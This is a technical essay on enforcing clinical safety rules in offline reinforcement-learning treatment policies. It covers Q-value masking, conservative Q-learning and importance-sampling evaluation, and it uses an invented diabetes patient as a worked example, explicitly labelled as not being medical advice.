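# Enforcing limits on treatments in learned clinical policies: constraining Q-functions and constraining stochastic policies

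## Learned treatment policies and the kinds of limits placed on them

A learned treatment policy is a decision rule that a computer derives from patient records. Given what a clinic knows about a patient, it returns a treatment or a probability for each treatment. Researchers have built such policies for sepsis, stroke, diabetes, mechanical ventilation and other settings in which clinicians decide repeatedly and the effect of one decision may show only after several more. Very few of these policies have reached patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviewed the field and found many policies but little evidence about what they do in actual care.

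A learned treatment policy is trained to improve outcomes as its designers have scored them, which does not guarantee that it will recommend only treatments that a safety rule permits. It might recommend metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, for someone whose kidneys are too weak for it. Designers can apply the rule to the policy's estimates of how good each treatment is and choose the best permitted one. Or they can apply it to the policy's probabilities by removing the forbidden treatments and rescaling the rest. The two methods can give different answers, and the second gives no answer if the policy assigns all its probability to forbidden treatments.

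### One clinic visit as a Markov decision process

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, used data from 1,302,461 outpatient visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At one such visit, a doctor has the patient's blood results, history and last prescription. She leaves the drugs unchanged, changes a dose or adds a new one. Later the patient returns with new blood results and she decides again.

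A Markov decision process describes this loop. The state, written s, is what the system knows about the patient at the moment of decision, which in Singapore meant 55 variables. The treatments, written a and called actions in the wider literature, are the available options; Singapore had 13. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and treatment. A reward r scores what happens, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and treatment. Medical records fit this assumption poorly because doctors see things that nobody writes down. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a version with partly hidden states may suit health care best.

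Designers choose the reward. Nambiar and colleagues gave 1 point if the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was at or below 7% at the next visit. They subtracted 2 points for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) and 4 for a complication or death, so one complication offsets four visits with HbA1c on target. Different weights could well produce a different policy, and the right weights cannot be determined from data, however much is collected.

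A policy π says how to treat patients in each state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each treatment in each state. To compare treatments one also needs a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from giving treatment a in state s and then following a stated policy. Q-functions obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

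The Q-value of a treatment is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leaves the patient in. For example, a hypothetical treatment might have a 60% chance of bringing HbA1c to target, a 5% chance of hypoglycaemia and a 2% chance of a complication. With the Singapore scoring, its expected immediate reward is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.42. If following the policy from the next visit onwards yields 1.5 points on average, and γ is 0.9, the Q-value is 0.42 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.77.

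That equation evaluates a policy somebody has already chosen. To find the best policy, one replaces the average over the policy's next treatments with a maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

A greedy policy always picks the treatment with the highest Q-value. Q-learning algorithms work this way and store no probabilities. Actor-critic algorithms train a stochastic policy and a Q-function together, shifting the policy's probabilities towards treatments with high Q-values. A system may therefore have both a stochastic policy and a Q-function, and the two may rank the treatments differently.

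### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning programs usually improve by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Because such trial and error is unacceptable with patients, offline reinforcement learning instead derives a policy from a fixed set of past records. The pattern of clinicians' decisions that produced those records is called the behaviour policy.

Behaviour policies in medicine choose some treatments far more often than others. In the Singapore data, the most common option, no change, accounts for 64.0% of visits, and the rarest for 0.01%, about 130 of 1.3 million visits. The most common choice is not always a good one. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where the patient's HbA1c was above target, which Nambiar and colleagues think may reflect short consultations and limited expertise in primary care.

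This unevenness is particularly harmful to Q-learning. For each recorded visit, the algorithm adds the reward to the highest Q-value of any treatment in the next state. But the record shows an outcome for only the treatment the clinician gave in that state. For the others, the algorithm uses its neural network's estimates, and where clinicians never gave a treatment to similar patients, there is no data to correct them. Some of these estimates will be too low and some too high, and taking the maximum selects the high ones.

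Suppose the best recorded treatment has a correct Q-value of 0.60, and the network assigns 0.90 to an unrecorded treatment whose true value is 0.30. The target for the previous visit then uses 0.90 instead of 0.60. With a discount factor of 0.99, that target is 0.297 too high, and most of the error carries over to the visit before that. A program that could try the treatment would observe the poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline program can't. More records of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which performance rose and then collapsed as training continued, even with larger datasets.

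The same thing happens with clinical data. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with six drug strategies and two decision points. Across about 450 training runs, value estimates taken from a policy's own Q-function were 5 to 131 times higher than those from a separate evaluation. In Singapore, Nambiar and colleagues compared a standard Q-learning method (DDQN) with conservative Q-learning, which adds a training penalty that lowers the Q-values of treatments outside the data. The standard method's choices matched the doctors' at 1.5% of visits, compared with 62.5% for the conservative method. A learned policy must differ from the doctors in some cases to improve on them, but 1.5% agreement seems much more likely to come from errors in the Q-values than from better treatment choices.

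A Q-value can be unreliable even when it is estimated from many records. Sicker patients get different treatment and have worse outcomes, so a Q-value can reflect the severity of the illness rather than the effect of the drug. One of Rhee's policies appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After Rhee removed the part of the reward predicted by the patients' condition on admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

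### A patient with five options

The calculations in later sections use one invented patient. The numbers are illustrative, and nothing in the example is medical advice. The patient has type 2 diabetes, blood sugar above target and poor kidney function, with an estimated filtration rate (eGFR) of 25, compared with 90 or more in healthy kidneys. The doctor can leave the prescription alone or add one of four drugs, including an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine; a DPP-4 inhibitor, which prolongs the action of hormones that stimulate insulin; and basal insulin, a long-acting injection.

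| Treatment | Q-value | Probability under the learned policy | Count among 200 similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 0.40 | 0.03 | 120 |
| B: add metformin | 0.70 | 0.60 | 50 |
| C: add an SGLT2 inhibitor | 0.65 | 0.36 | 24 |
| D: add a DPP-4 inhibitor | 0.55 | 0.01 | 6 |
| E: add basal insulin | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

With no rules in force, the greedy policy picks metformin. The stochastic policy picks metformin or the SGLT2 inhibitor 96% of the time.

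Insulin has the third-highest Q-value, 0.60, but no recorded patient received it, so that value is pure extrapolation. The policy gives insulin a probability of zero because some offline methods build the policy by multiplying the clinicians' probability of choosing each treatment by a factor that grows with its Q-value, and a treatment the clinicians never chose stays at zero.

The counts also cover 200 broadly similar patients without separating them by kidney function. Many of the 50 who got metformin may have had healthy kidneys, and the table doesn't show how many had kidneys like this patient's.

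Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another, here the stochastic policy, would perform. The classic method, importance sampling, weights each recorded outcome by the learned policy's probability of giving that treatment divided by the clinicians' probability. Clinicians gave the SGLT2 inhibitor to 24 of 200 patients, a share of 0.12, while the learned policy gives it with probability 0.36, so each of those 24 outcomes gets a weight of 3. Each of the 120 no-change outcomes gets 0.03/0.60, or 0.05. The estimate therefore depends heavily on relatively few patients. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 79. Weights multiply over successive visits, so after five such decisions the effective sample size would be about two. Importance sampling also can't evaluate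 the use of insulin here, because the data contain no outcomes for it. At full scale, Rhee had an effective sample size of 0.21% and turned to fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a new Q-function to the policy being tested, but this method must assume that the fitted function can represent the true values.

### Four kinds of limit

The word "constraint" has several meanings in this literature, and four are worth separating because a policy can satisfy any one of them while violating the others.

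A ban on single decisions specifies an allowed set of treatments for each state, which contains every treatment that no safety rule bars. Nambiar and colleagues took four such rules from clinical guidelines. The rules bar metformin when eGFR is below 30, SGLT2 inhibitors when it is below 45, GLP-1 drugs after pancreatitis, and sulphonylureas over the age of 70. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes this kind of limit as a cost c(s, a) that must stay under a threshold at every step with probability one, and mentions medical treatment as one of its uses. If barred treatments have a cost of 1, allowed treatments have a cost of 0, and the threshold is 0, this formula is a ban. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that such limits are hard to learn and that designers often enforce them from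 outside, with a filter on the policy's output.

A large penalty in the reward discourages a policy from breaking a rule but does not prevent it. If the penalty is 4 points and breaking the rule is expected to gain 5 points elsewhere, the policy will break it. For this reason, Zhao warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as negative rewards.

A designer can also cap a treatment's probability. The learned policy gives metformin with probability 0.60, and a cap of 0.20 would force it down to that or less. A cap suits a treatment that is risky but not forbidden. It requires a stochastic policy, because a greedy policy gives every treatment a probability of either 0 or 1. Wachi and colleagues list a related limit, on the expected cost at each step. If metformin costs 1 and everything else 0, the expected cost is the probability of metformin averaged over all patients who reach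 that step. This limit is weaker than a cap applied in every state, because low probabilities for some patients can offset high ones for others.

A cost limit goes further in the same direction. It puts an upper bound on the expected amount of rule-breaking or harm over the whole course of treatment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma_c^{\,h}\,c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi$$

Here h counts the visits, γ_c discounts later costs and ξ is the limit. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations in safe reinforcement learning, partly because the left-hand side has the same form as the expected reward, so existing algorithms adapt to it easily. The later section on guarantees covers what such methods can ensure. If each barred treatment has a cost of 1 and ξ is 0.05, a policy that gives one barred treatment to 5 patients in every 100 complies, even if those five have the weakest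 kidneys. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ_c at 0.9, a barred treatment ten visits from now counts about a third as much as one today. Zhao concludes that expected limits may not suffice where a rare violation is severe.

If costs are never negative and the discount is above zero, setting ξ to 0 turns the cost limit into a ban, because the expected total can be zero only if every breach has probability zero. Nambiar and colleagues start from an expected-cost formula and note that the threshold can be zero for strict guidelines. They then enforce the rules directly on each decision.

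The remaining kind of limit restricts the policy to treatments with support, meaning those given to similar patients often enough in the data for their effects to be estimated. It is meant to keep the policy away from the invented Q-values described above. A well-known example is batch-constrained Q-learning, which *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) presents as a remedy for the problem. Levine and colleagues group such methods under "policy constraints", by which they mean only that the learned policy must stay close to the behaviour policy.

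"Close" can mean two things. Some methods compare the probabilities with which the policy and the clinicians choose each treatment. If clinicians had chosen among the five treatments at random, a tight limit on that difference would force the learned policy to choose nearly at random too, even with excellent data on every option. Other methods only require that clinicians have used a treatment, so the policy can give the best of the used treatments every time. Levine and colleagues think the second is generally the better aim.

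Neither version is a safety rule. Safety rules and support restrictions test different things, and they give opposite results for metformin and insulin. The Singapore rules bar metformin for the invented patient, but a support restriction would probably allow it because 50 of the 200 similar patients received it. No kidney rule bars insulin, but a support restriction would remove it.

Policies that stay close to clinicians' choices tend to break fewer rules, because clinicians mostly follow them. In Singapore, doctors complied at between 98.1% and 100% of the visits where a given rule applied. Compliance was 98.7% to 99.7% for conservative Q-learning at its standard setting, and 88.1% to 94.3% for ordinary Q-learning. But conservative Q-learning's compliance comes from the clinicians' records, and it can fall when those records are weighted differently. When Nambiar and colleagues rebalanced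 the training records so that rare treatments counted for more, the conservative method's compliance with the age rule on sulphonylureas fell to 93.1%, no better than ordinary Q-learning. Even 99.7% would be poor for a rule that should always hold. Zhao notes more generally that a conservative algorithm does not guarantee clinical safety.

### Two sets of rules for the same patient

In case one, only the kidney rules apply. The patient's eGFR is 25, so the rules bar B and C, which have the highest Q-values and together receive nearly all of the policy's probability. The allowed treatments are A, D and E.

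Case two keeps the kidney rules and adds two restrictions. The first requires the doctor to intensify treatment while blood sugar is above target, which bars A. The second is the patient's recorded intolerance to DPP-4 inhibitors, which bars D. Only E, basal insulin, remains in the allowed set. Its Q-value is 0.60, the learned policy gives it a probability of 0, and none of the 200 patients received it.

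## Constraining the Q-function: choosing the best allowed treatment

A greedy policy picks the treatment with the highest Q-value, so the obvious way to make it obey a ban is to remove the barred treatments first and pick the highest Q-value among the rest. If 𝒜(s) is the allowed set in state s, the masked policy is

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Code usually replaces the Q-value of each barred treatment with minus infinity before taking the maximum. Replacing it with zero could select a barred treatment. Under the Singapore scoring, a complication subtracts 4 points, so a very sick patient may have a negative Q-value for every allowed treatment, and a barred treatment set to zero would then have the highest value.

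As long as the allowed set is correct and not empty, this policy never returns a barred treatment, even if the Q-values are completely wrong. Masking does not change the greedy choice when that choice is already allowed. But it does not improve the Q-values of the allowed treatments, and the policy chooses among those treatments by Q-value alone.

In case one, the kidney rules bar metformin (B, 0.70) and the SGLT2 inhibitor (C, 0.65). That leaves no change (A, 0.40), the DPP-4 inhibitor (D, 0.55) and basal insulin (E, 0.60), so the masked policy picks insulin. Without the mask, it would have picked metformin, which has 50 records. Insulin has no records, so its value is an extrapolation, and it leads the DPP-4 inhibitor, which has six, by 0.05. Insulin may well be the right choice for this patient, but there is no evidence for that in these records.

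Support thresholds, which a later section covers, are one remedy. A training method that distrusts unrecorded treatments is another.

### What conservative Q-learning does to the choice

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes how the network learns its Q-values and leaves the selection rule as it was. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, give its training objective for a finite list of treatments. With the factor of one half that Nambiar and colleagues include, it reads

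$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here π_β is the behaviour policy and y is the Bellman target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first term, a penalty with strength α, lowers Q-values that are high relative to the others and raises the Q-values of treatments that clinicians often gave. The second term is ordinary Q-learning, applied only to recorded treatments.

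For a single state one can find where the two terms balance. Let p(a) be the share of treatment a in the sum of exponentials, e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,b). Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s,a) to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{p(a)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}\right)$$

A treatment loses value when p(a) exceeds the clinicians' probability of giving it and gains value when p(a) is smaller. Suppose the Q-values in the table are the Bellman targets for the invented patient, and α is 0.1. Solving the equations together gives about 0.46 for A, 0.68 for B, 0.53 for C and 0.08 for D. Insulin has no records, so nothing pulls its value back up, and in a table of separate values the penalty pushes it down without limit. (A neural network shares its parameters across states and treatments, so there the fall is finite.)

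The masked policy now picks A, no change. The penalty has removed the extrapolated choice, but it has also cut the DPP-4 inhibitor's Q-value from 0.55 to 0.08, because only 3% of similar patients received that drug, and raised the Q-value of "no change" above its training target. This patient's blood sugar is above target, and Nambiar and colleagues suspect that the habit of leaving prescriptions unchanged is a fault in the Singapore records.

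They respond by resampling the training records so that rare treatments appear more often and common ones less often. If resampling multiplies a treatment's frequency by w, the ratio in the formula becomes p(a)/(w·π_β(a|s)), so the penalty on a rare treatment shrinks. Resampling can't reduce the penalty on insulin here, because there are no insulin records to resample.

Researchers have not settled how strong the penalty should be. Zou and colleagues trained policies to dose two drugs that raise blood pressure in septic shock, and chose α using validation data. Four of the nine models in their first comparison used an α of zero, and they dropped the penalty for their final evaluation. They relied instead on the list of options, which contains no dose of norepinephrine above 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and, in one version, only small steps up or down. Such a list can enforce a limit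 that is the same for everyone without a mask, but a limit that depends on the patient, such as a kidney rule, needs one.

### Masking at execution and masking in the update

The masked policy above applies the rules at one point only, when the system recommends a treatment. During training, the Bellman equation still takes its maximum over all treatments, including those that the rules will bar at the next visit. One can restrict that maximum as well:

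$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The two versions can recommend different treatments even when both obey every rule. Suppose a patient has two visits and rewards are not discounted. At the first visit, treatments X and Y are both allowed, and neither earns an immediate reward. X leads to a state where the best treatment is worth 10 but is not allowed, and the best allowed treatment is worth 2. Y leads to a state with an allowed treatment worth 5.

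| | Learned value of X | Learned value of Y | First choice | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking at execution only | 10 | 5 | X | 2 |
| Masking in the update too | 2 | 5 | Y | 5 |

With execution-only masking, the value of X includes a reward that the rules prevent the patient from getting. The mask blocks the disallowed treatment at the second visit, but by then the better course of treatment is no longer available.

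In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) use a similar example to prove that execution-only masking, which they call "Safe Policy Extraction", is not guaranteed to find the best policy that obeys the rules. In their example, the forbidden path is worth 3. Execution-only masking ends with a value of 1, while masking in the update finds the safe path worth 2.

Kalweit and colleagues then tested both versions on lane changing in a traffic simulator, training every method on the same fixed batch of 500,000 recorded steps. They rewarded staying close to a desired speed and set rules on collisions, keeping right and the number of lane changes. Over ten training runs, the execution-only driver performed worst and never changed lane. The driver trained with masking in the update was the only one that obeyed every rule at every step, and it also drove fast. Even when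 trained on recordings of German motorways, it beat an execution-only driver trained in the simulator.

The gap could be much smaller in a clinic, because a contraindication may affect only one visit in fifty, while a keep-right rule applies almost all the time on a motorway. But it won't be smaller for some patients. The invented patient's eGFR is 25 and will probably still be below 30 at the next visit. If the Q-values in the table came from training without a mask, they were calculated as if the doctor could add metformin then. Correcting this could erase insulin's lead of 0.05 over the DPP-4 inhibitor.

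Masking in the update requires the designer to know the allowed set at the next state of every training record, which means having the next visit's kidney function and age. The Singapore data contain these. The allowed set must also never be empty, because the maximum over an empty set is undefined. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) includes this assumption in its problem definition. If a guideline changes, the designer must retrain the Q-function, but can edit an execution mask the same day. Records in which a clinician broke a rule remain usable in either version, because the restriction applies to the next state's maximum and not to the recorded treatment.

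One still has to mask barred treatments at execution after masking them in the update, because the Q-function keeps a value for each of them, and that value may be the highest.

Sepsis researchers already restrict the maximum during training, but to avoid treatments clinicians rarely chose rather than to enforce safety rules. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), for example, uses batch-constrained Q-learning to exclude next treatments whose estimated probability under clinicians falls below a threshold. A designer can also apply the safety rules to the treatments that remain. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), which also uses sepsis data, combines safety limits with a restriction to states and treatments supported by the data.

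### The Singapore diabetes study

The fullest published test of masking on clinical records is still the 2023 study by Nambiar and colleagues, which applied the mask only at execution. Their patients averaged about 18 visits. Three of the 13 options were to maintain, increase or decrease the current doses, and the other ten each added a drug from a different group. Each of the four contraindication rules barred one of those groups.

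They split the patients 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets and repeated everything with three random seeds. They tested CQL with α between 0.1 and 1.0, and CQL with resampling, in which they removed records of common treatments (undersampling), duplicated records of rare ones (oversampling), or did both until every treatment had the same number of records. Doing both multiplied the frequency of the rarest treatment by 776. The comparison method, a double deep Q-network (DDQN), uses one network to select the best next treatment and another to value it. This reduces overestimation somewhat, but both networks learn from the same records and so have the same gaps in what they learn.

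They scored each policy by its estimated total reward per patient, using weighted importance sampling, a version of importance sampling that divides by the average weight. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds. "Age rule" means the ban on adding sulphonylureas for patients over 70, which the learned policies broke more often than any other rule in most versions.

| Policy | Same choice as doctors | Age rule obeyed before masking | Score before masking | Score after masking |
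|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 62.5% | 98.7% | 3.653 ± 0.983 | 3.698 ± 0.947 |
| CQL, α = 0.5 | 64.3% | 98.9% | 3.580 ± 0.820 | 3.663 ± 0.695 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 98.4% | 5.530 ± 1.018 | 5.496 ± 0.963 |
| CQL, oversampling | 61.5% | 98.2% | 4.070 ± 1.374 | 4.049 ± 1.342 |
| CQL, undersampling | 43.6% | 95.4% | 5.082 ± 1.062 | 5.763 ± 1.235 |
| CQL, both | 41.3% | 93.1% | 5.721 ± 0.392 | 4.668 ± 1.692 |
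| DDQN | 1.5% | 93.1% | −3.055 ± 1.577 | −0.190 ± 3.152 |
| Clinicians | 100% | 98.1% | −6.741 ± 3.549 | not applicable |

After masking, every learned policy complies fully by construction.

Nambiar and colleagues conclude that masking lowers CQL's scores only slightly. That seems right for CQL without resampling, where no score changed by more than 0.1. The conclusion is harder to accept for the policy with the best score before masking, whose score fell 18%, from 5.721 to 4.668. Scores for two undersampling settings in the appendix also fell, from 5.738 to 4.028 and from 5.297 to 4.441. The main results instead show the undersampling score rising from 5.082 to 5.763, but this pair of figures matches none of the three settings in the appendix.

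It isn't clear that the mask caused these falls. The standard deviation of the masked score for "both" is 1.692 over three seeds, which is larger than the fall itself. The scores before and after masking also seem to come from different networks. All four rules bar adding a drug, so masking a given network can't raise the share of visits at which it recommends more treatment. Yet in the two undersampling settings whose scores fell, that share rose after masking, from 63.6% to 64.6% and from 60.9% to 62.7%. This is probably because Nambiar and colleagues chose the network for the masked results by its masked score on the validation data, according to an appendix caption. The change in score therefore mixes the effect of the mask with the effect of switching networks. A cleaner experiment would have masked the same network and reported the difference for each seed.

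### Softening gives barred treatments some probability again

Using importance sampling to evaluate a greedy policy creates a further problem with the scores. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a patient's whole history gets a weight of zero if the clinician chose a different treatment from the policy's at any visit. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) warns that most weights will be zero unless the policy closely resembles what physicians already do.

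CQL agreed with the doctors at 62.5% of visits. If agreement were independent from visit to visit, the doctors' treatment would agree with CQL's at all 18 visits for about 2 patients in 10,000, or about three of the roughly 14,000 in the test set. Agreement probably clusters in patients whose treatment rarely changes, so the true number would be higher, but these patients would still be an unusual group to base a score on.

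The usual remedy is to "soften" the policy before evaluating it. Nambiar and colleagues used a softening factor of 0.99, which most naturally means that the policy's choice gets a probability of 0.99 and the other 12 treatments share the remaining 0.01, or about 0.0008 each. Those 12 include the treatments that the mask removed. For a patient with an eGFR of 25, the evaluated policy gives metformin or an SGLT2 inhibitor with a total probability of about 0.0017 per visit. Over 18 such visits, the chance of at least one barred treatment is 3%, whereas it is zero under the policy that a clinic would install.

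Among the visits where policy and doctor disagreed, softening can give a breach of the rules hundreds of times the weight of a routine decision, because breaches are rare. If the clinicians' estimated probability of adding metformin at this eGFR is 0.002, a visit at which a doctor did so gets a factor of about 0.0008/0.002, or 0.42, when the correct factor for the masked policy is 0. An ordinary visit at which the doctor made no change, with probability 0.64, and the policy would have added an allowed drug gets a factor of only 0.0013.

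A designer could avoid this by spreading the 0.01 over allowed treatments only. This would exclude histories in which a clinician broke a rule, which is correct for a policy that never breaks one, but it would leave less data.

Nambiar and colleagues softened the clinicians' policy in the same way, to make the comparison fair. If the printed formulas describe what they ran, the clinicians' score of −6.741 is hard to interpret. Each recorded choice gets a weight of 0.99 divided by its estimated probability, so a visit where the treatment's estimated probability was 1 in 100 counts 64 times as much as a visit with the standard treatment. The score then mostly reflects patients whose doctors did something unusual, and those patients were probably sicker than average. Averaging the recorded rewards would have measured the clinicians' results without any weights.

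Later work has criticized this kind of score. Rhee considers importance sampling unreliable on the Singapore data, where the most common treatment is 6,400 times as frequent as the rarest, even before accounting for confounding. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead runs policies trained on fixed data in simulated patients. Researchers can evaluate a masked policy exactly as written this way, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

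### Why masking might cost little, and when it might not

Nambiar and colleagues also argue, independently of the scores, that masking should barely reduce performance. Their premises, both familiar from the compliance figures, are that clinicians nearly always obey the rules and that offline methods such as CQL stay close to what clinicians do. The mask therefore seldom changes the chosen treatment, and the masked policy performs about as well as the unmasked one.

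The first premise holds in Singapore, but it depends on that health system and those four rules, so a designer would have to check it again elsewhere.

The second premise is weaker. CQL at α = 1.0 does stay close to what the doctors did, but designers can loosen that constraint, and the versions that scored highest before masking agreed with the doctors least often. Agreement fell from 62.5% at α = 1.0 to 41.3% in the version with both kinds of resampling, and breaches of the age rule rose from 1.3% to 6.9% of the relevant visits. Designers who choose a policy for its estimated improvement over current practice will therefore tend to choose one for which this premise is less true.

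Overall agreement with the doctors also doesn't predict compliance very well. CQL with both kinds of resampling agreed with the doctors far more often than DDQN did, but the two obeyed the age rule equally often. Agreement is an average over all visits and treatments, most of which involve no rule. How often the mask intervenes depends on the policy's behaviour in the few states where a rule applies and the barred treatment has a high Q-value.

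Rhee's more recent stroke study used CQL with α = 4.0 for its main policy, a stronger setting than any in Singapore, though the two penalties aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales. Execution masks enforced four rules, one of which required an anticoagulant for patients with a history of atrial fibrillation. Before masking, 6% of the policy's recommendations broke a rule, and the masks caught all of them. A conservative method can therefore still break rules fairly often, even in a registry of specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely. Two further rules, on liver disease and drug allergy, could not be applied because the registry lacked the necessary columns. A mask can only enforce a rule if the recorded state includes the information that triggers it. Out-of-date measurements cause similar problems, which the section on guarantees discusses.

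Even if the mask seldom intervenes, it might reduce performance substantially when it does. Rare interventions imply a small loss only if the damage each one can do is bounded. DDQN's mean score instead rose from −3.055 to −0.190 after masking, perhaps because some of its barred recommendations rested on inflated Q-values. But the standard deviation after masking is 3.152, and three seeds are too few to establish that masking helped.

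### Property 1, its proof and its limits

Nambiar and colleagues offer such a bound as their Property 1. Let V^π(s₀) be the expected total discounted reward from a patient's first state under policy π. Let π be the learned policy before masking and π_mask the same policy after masking. Let π* be the best policy when there are no rules and π_c* the best policy that obeys them. Every reward lies between r_min and r_max. Then

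$$\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi_c^*}(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi_{\text{mask}}}(s_0)]\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Pr\big[\exists t:\pi(s_t)\notin\mathcal{A}(s_t)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi^*}(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s_0)]$$

The left side measures how far the masked policy falls short of the best policy that follows the rules. On the right, the first term is the loss from masking, and the last two terms together measure how far the unmasked policy falls short of the best unrestricted one.

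To prove it, split the left side into three differences by adding and subtracting the values of π* and π:

$$\big(V^{\pi_c^*}-V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}\big)+\big(V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_{\text{mask}}}\big)$$

The first difference is zero or negative, because a policy that must obey the limits cannot do better than the best policy without them. The second already appears on the right side of the bound. For the third, suppose the same patient is treated under π and under π_mask, with the same chance events. Until π picks a barred treatment, the treatments and the patient's states are identical under both policies. If π never picks one, the rewards are equal. Otherwise, they differ by at most r_max − r_min at each visit, so the total discounted difference is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). If P is the probability that π ever picks a barred treatment, the third difference is at most P(r_max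 − r_min)/(1 − γ), which completes the proof.

The sum over time steps is unnecessary in this proof. The event "there exists a t at which π picks a barred treatment" already covers every visit, so each term of the printed sum is the same probability P, and the sum equals (T + 1)P. The printed inequality still holds because P is not negative, but it is looser than necessary by a factor of T + 1, which is 18 for 18 visits. Perhaps the intended term was the probability of a breach at visit t specifically. Summing those probabilities also gives a valid upper bound on P, and one can estimate it from compliance rates per visit.

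Even without the sum, the bound is too weak to be reassuring about the Singapore policies. Their rewards range from −6 to 1, a span of 7 points. Nambiar and colleagues state no discount factor, so we leave the 18 visits undiscounted, which gives a maximum difference of 7 × 18 = 126 points (the infinite-horizon formula with γ = 0.99 would give 700). For a patient who is over 70 throughout, we assume that breaches are independent from visit to visit.

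| Policy | Breaches of the age rule per visit | Probability P of at least one breach | Bound on the cost of masking | With the printed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 1.3% | 0.21 | 26 points | 476 points |
| CQL, both kinds of resampling | 6.9% | 0.72 | 91 points | 1,642 points |

The lowest and highest scores in the study differ by about 12.5 points, so bounds of 26 and 91 are uninformative. Breaches probably cluster in certain patients, which would make P smaller, but P would have to be below 0.8% to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point. The other two terms are also unknown, because the value of the best unrestricted policy can't be determined from past records.

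A weak bound doesn't show that masking is costly. It allows for the worst conceivable outcome after every breach, whereas the second-best treatment is often nearly as good as the best. An exact expression for the third difference takes this into account:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi_{\text{mask}}}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mask}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi(s_t))-Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi_{\text{mask}}(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

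The formula follows from switching between the two policies one visit later each time and adding up the changes. The bracket is zero when the mask allows the greedy treatment. Otherwise, it is the greedy treatment's Q-value minus its replacement's. For the invented patient, this is 0.70 − 0.60, or 0.10 points at this visit. The formula requires correct Q-values, but the 0.60 is for insulin, for which the records contain no outcomes.

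This expression also compares the masked policy with the unmasked policy, even though the rules forbid the unmasked one. In the two-visit example, the unmasked policy earns 10 and the masked policy earns 2, and the loss of 8 is the gap in Q-values at the second visit. Of that loss, 5 points are unavoidable, because the best policy that follows the rules earns only 5. The other 3 points are lost because the mask was left out of the update.

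## Constraining a stochastic policy: removing barred treatments and rescaling the rest

A stochastic policy has a probability for each treatment, so a designer can impose a ban on it without using Q-values at all. One sets the probability of every barred treatment to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. That sum is the allowed mass:

$$Z(s)=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}(s)}\pi(a|s),\qquad \pi_{\mathcal{A}}(a|s)=\begin{cases}\pi(a|s)/Z(s) & \text{if } a\in\mathcal{A}(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

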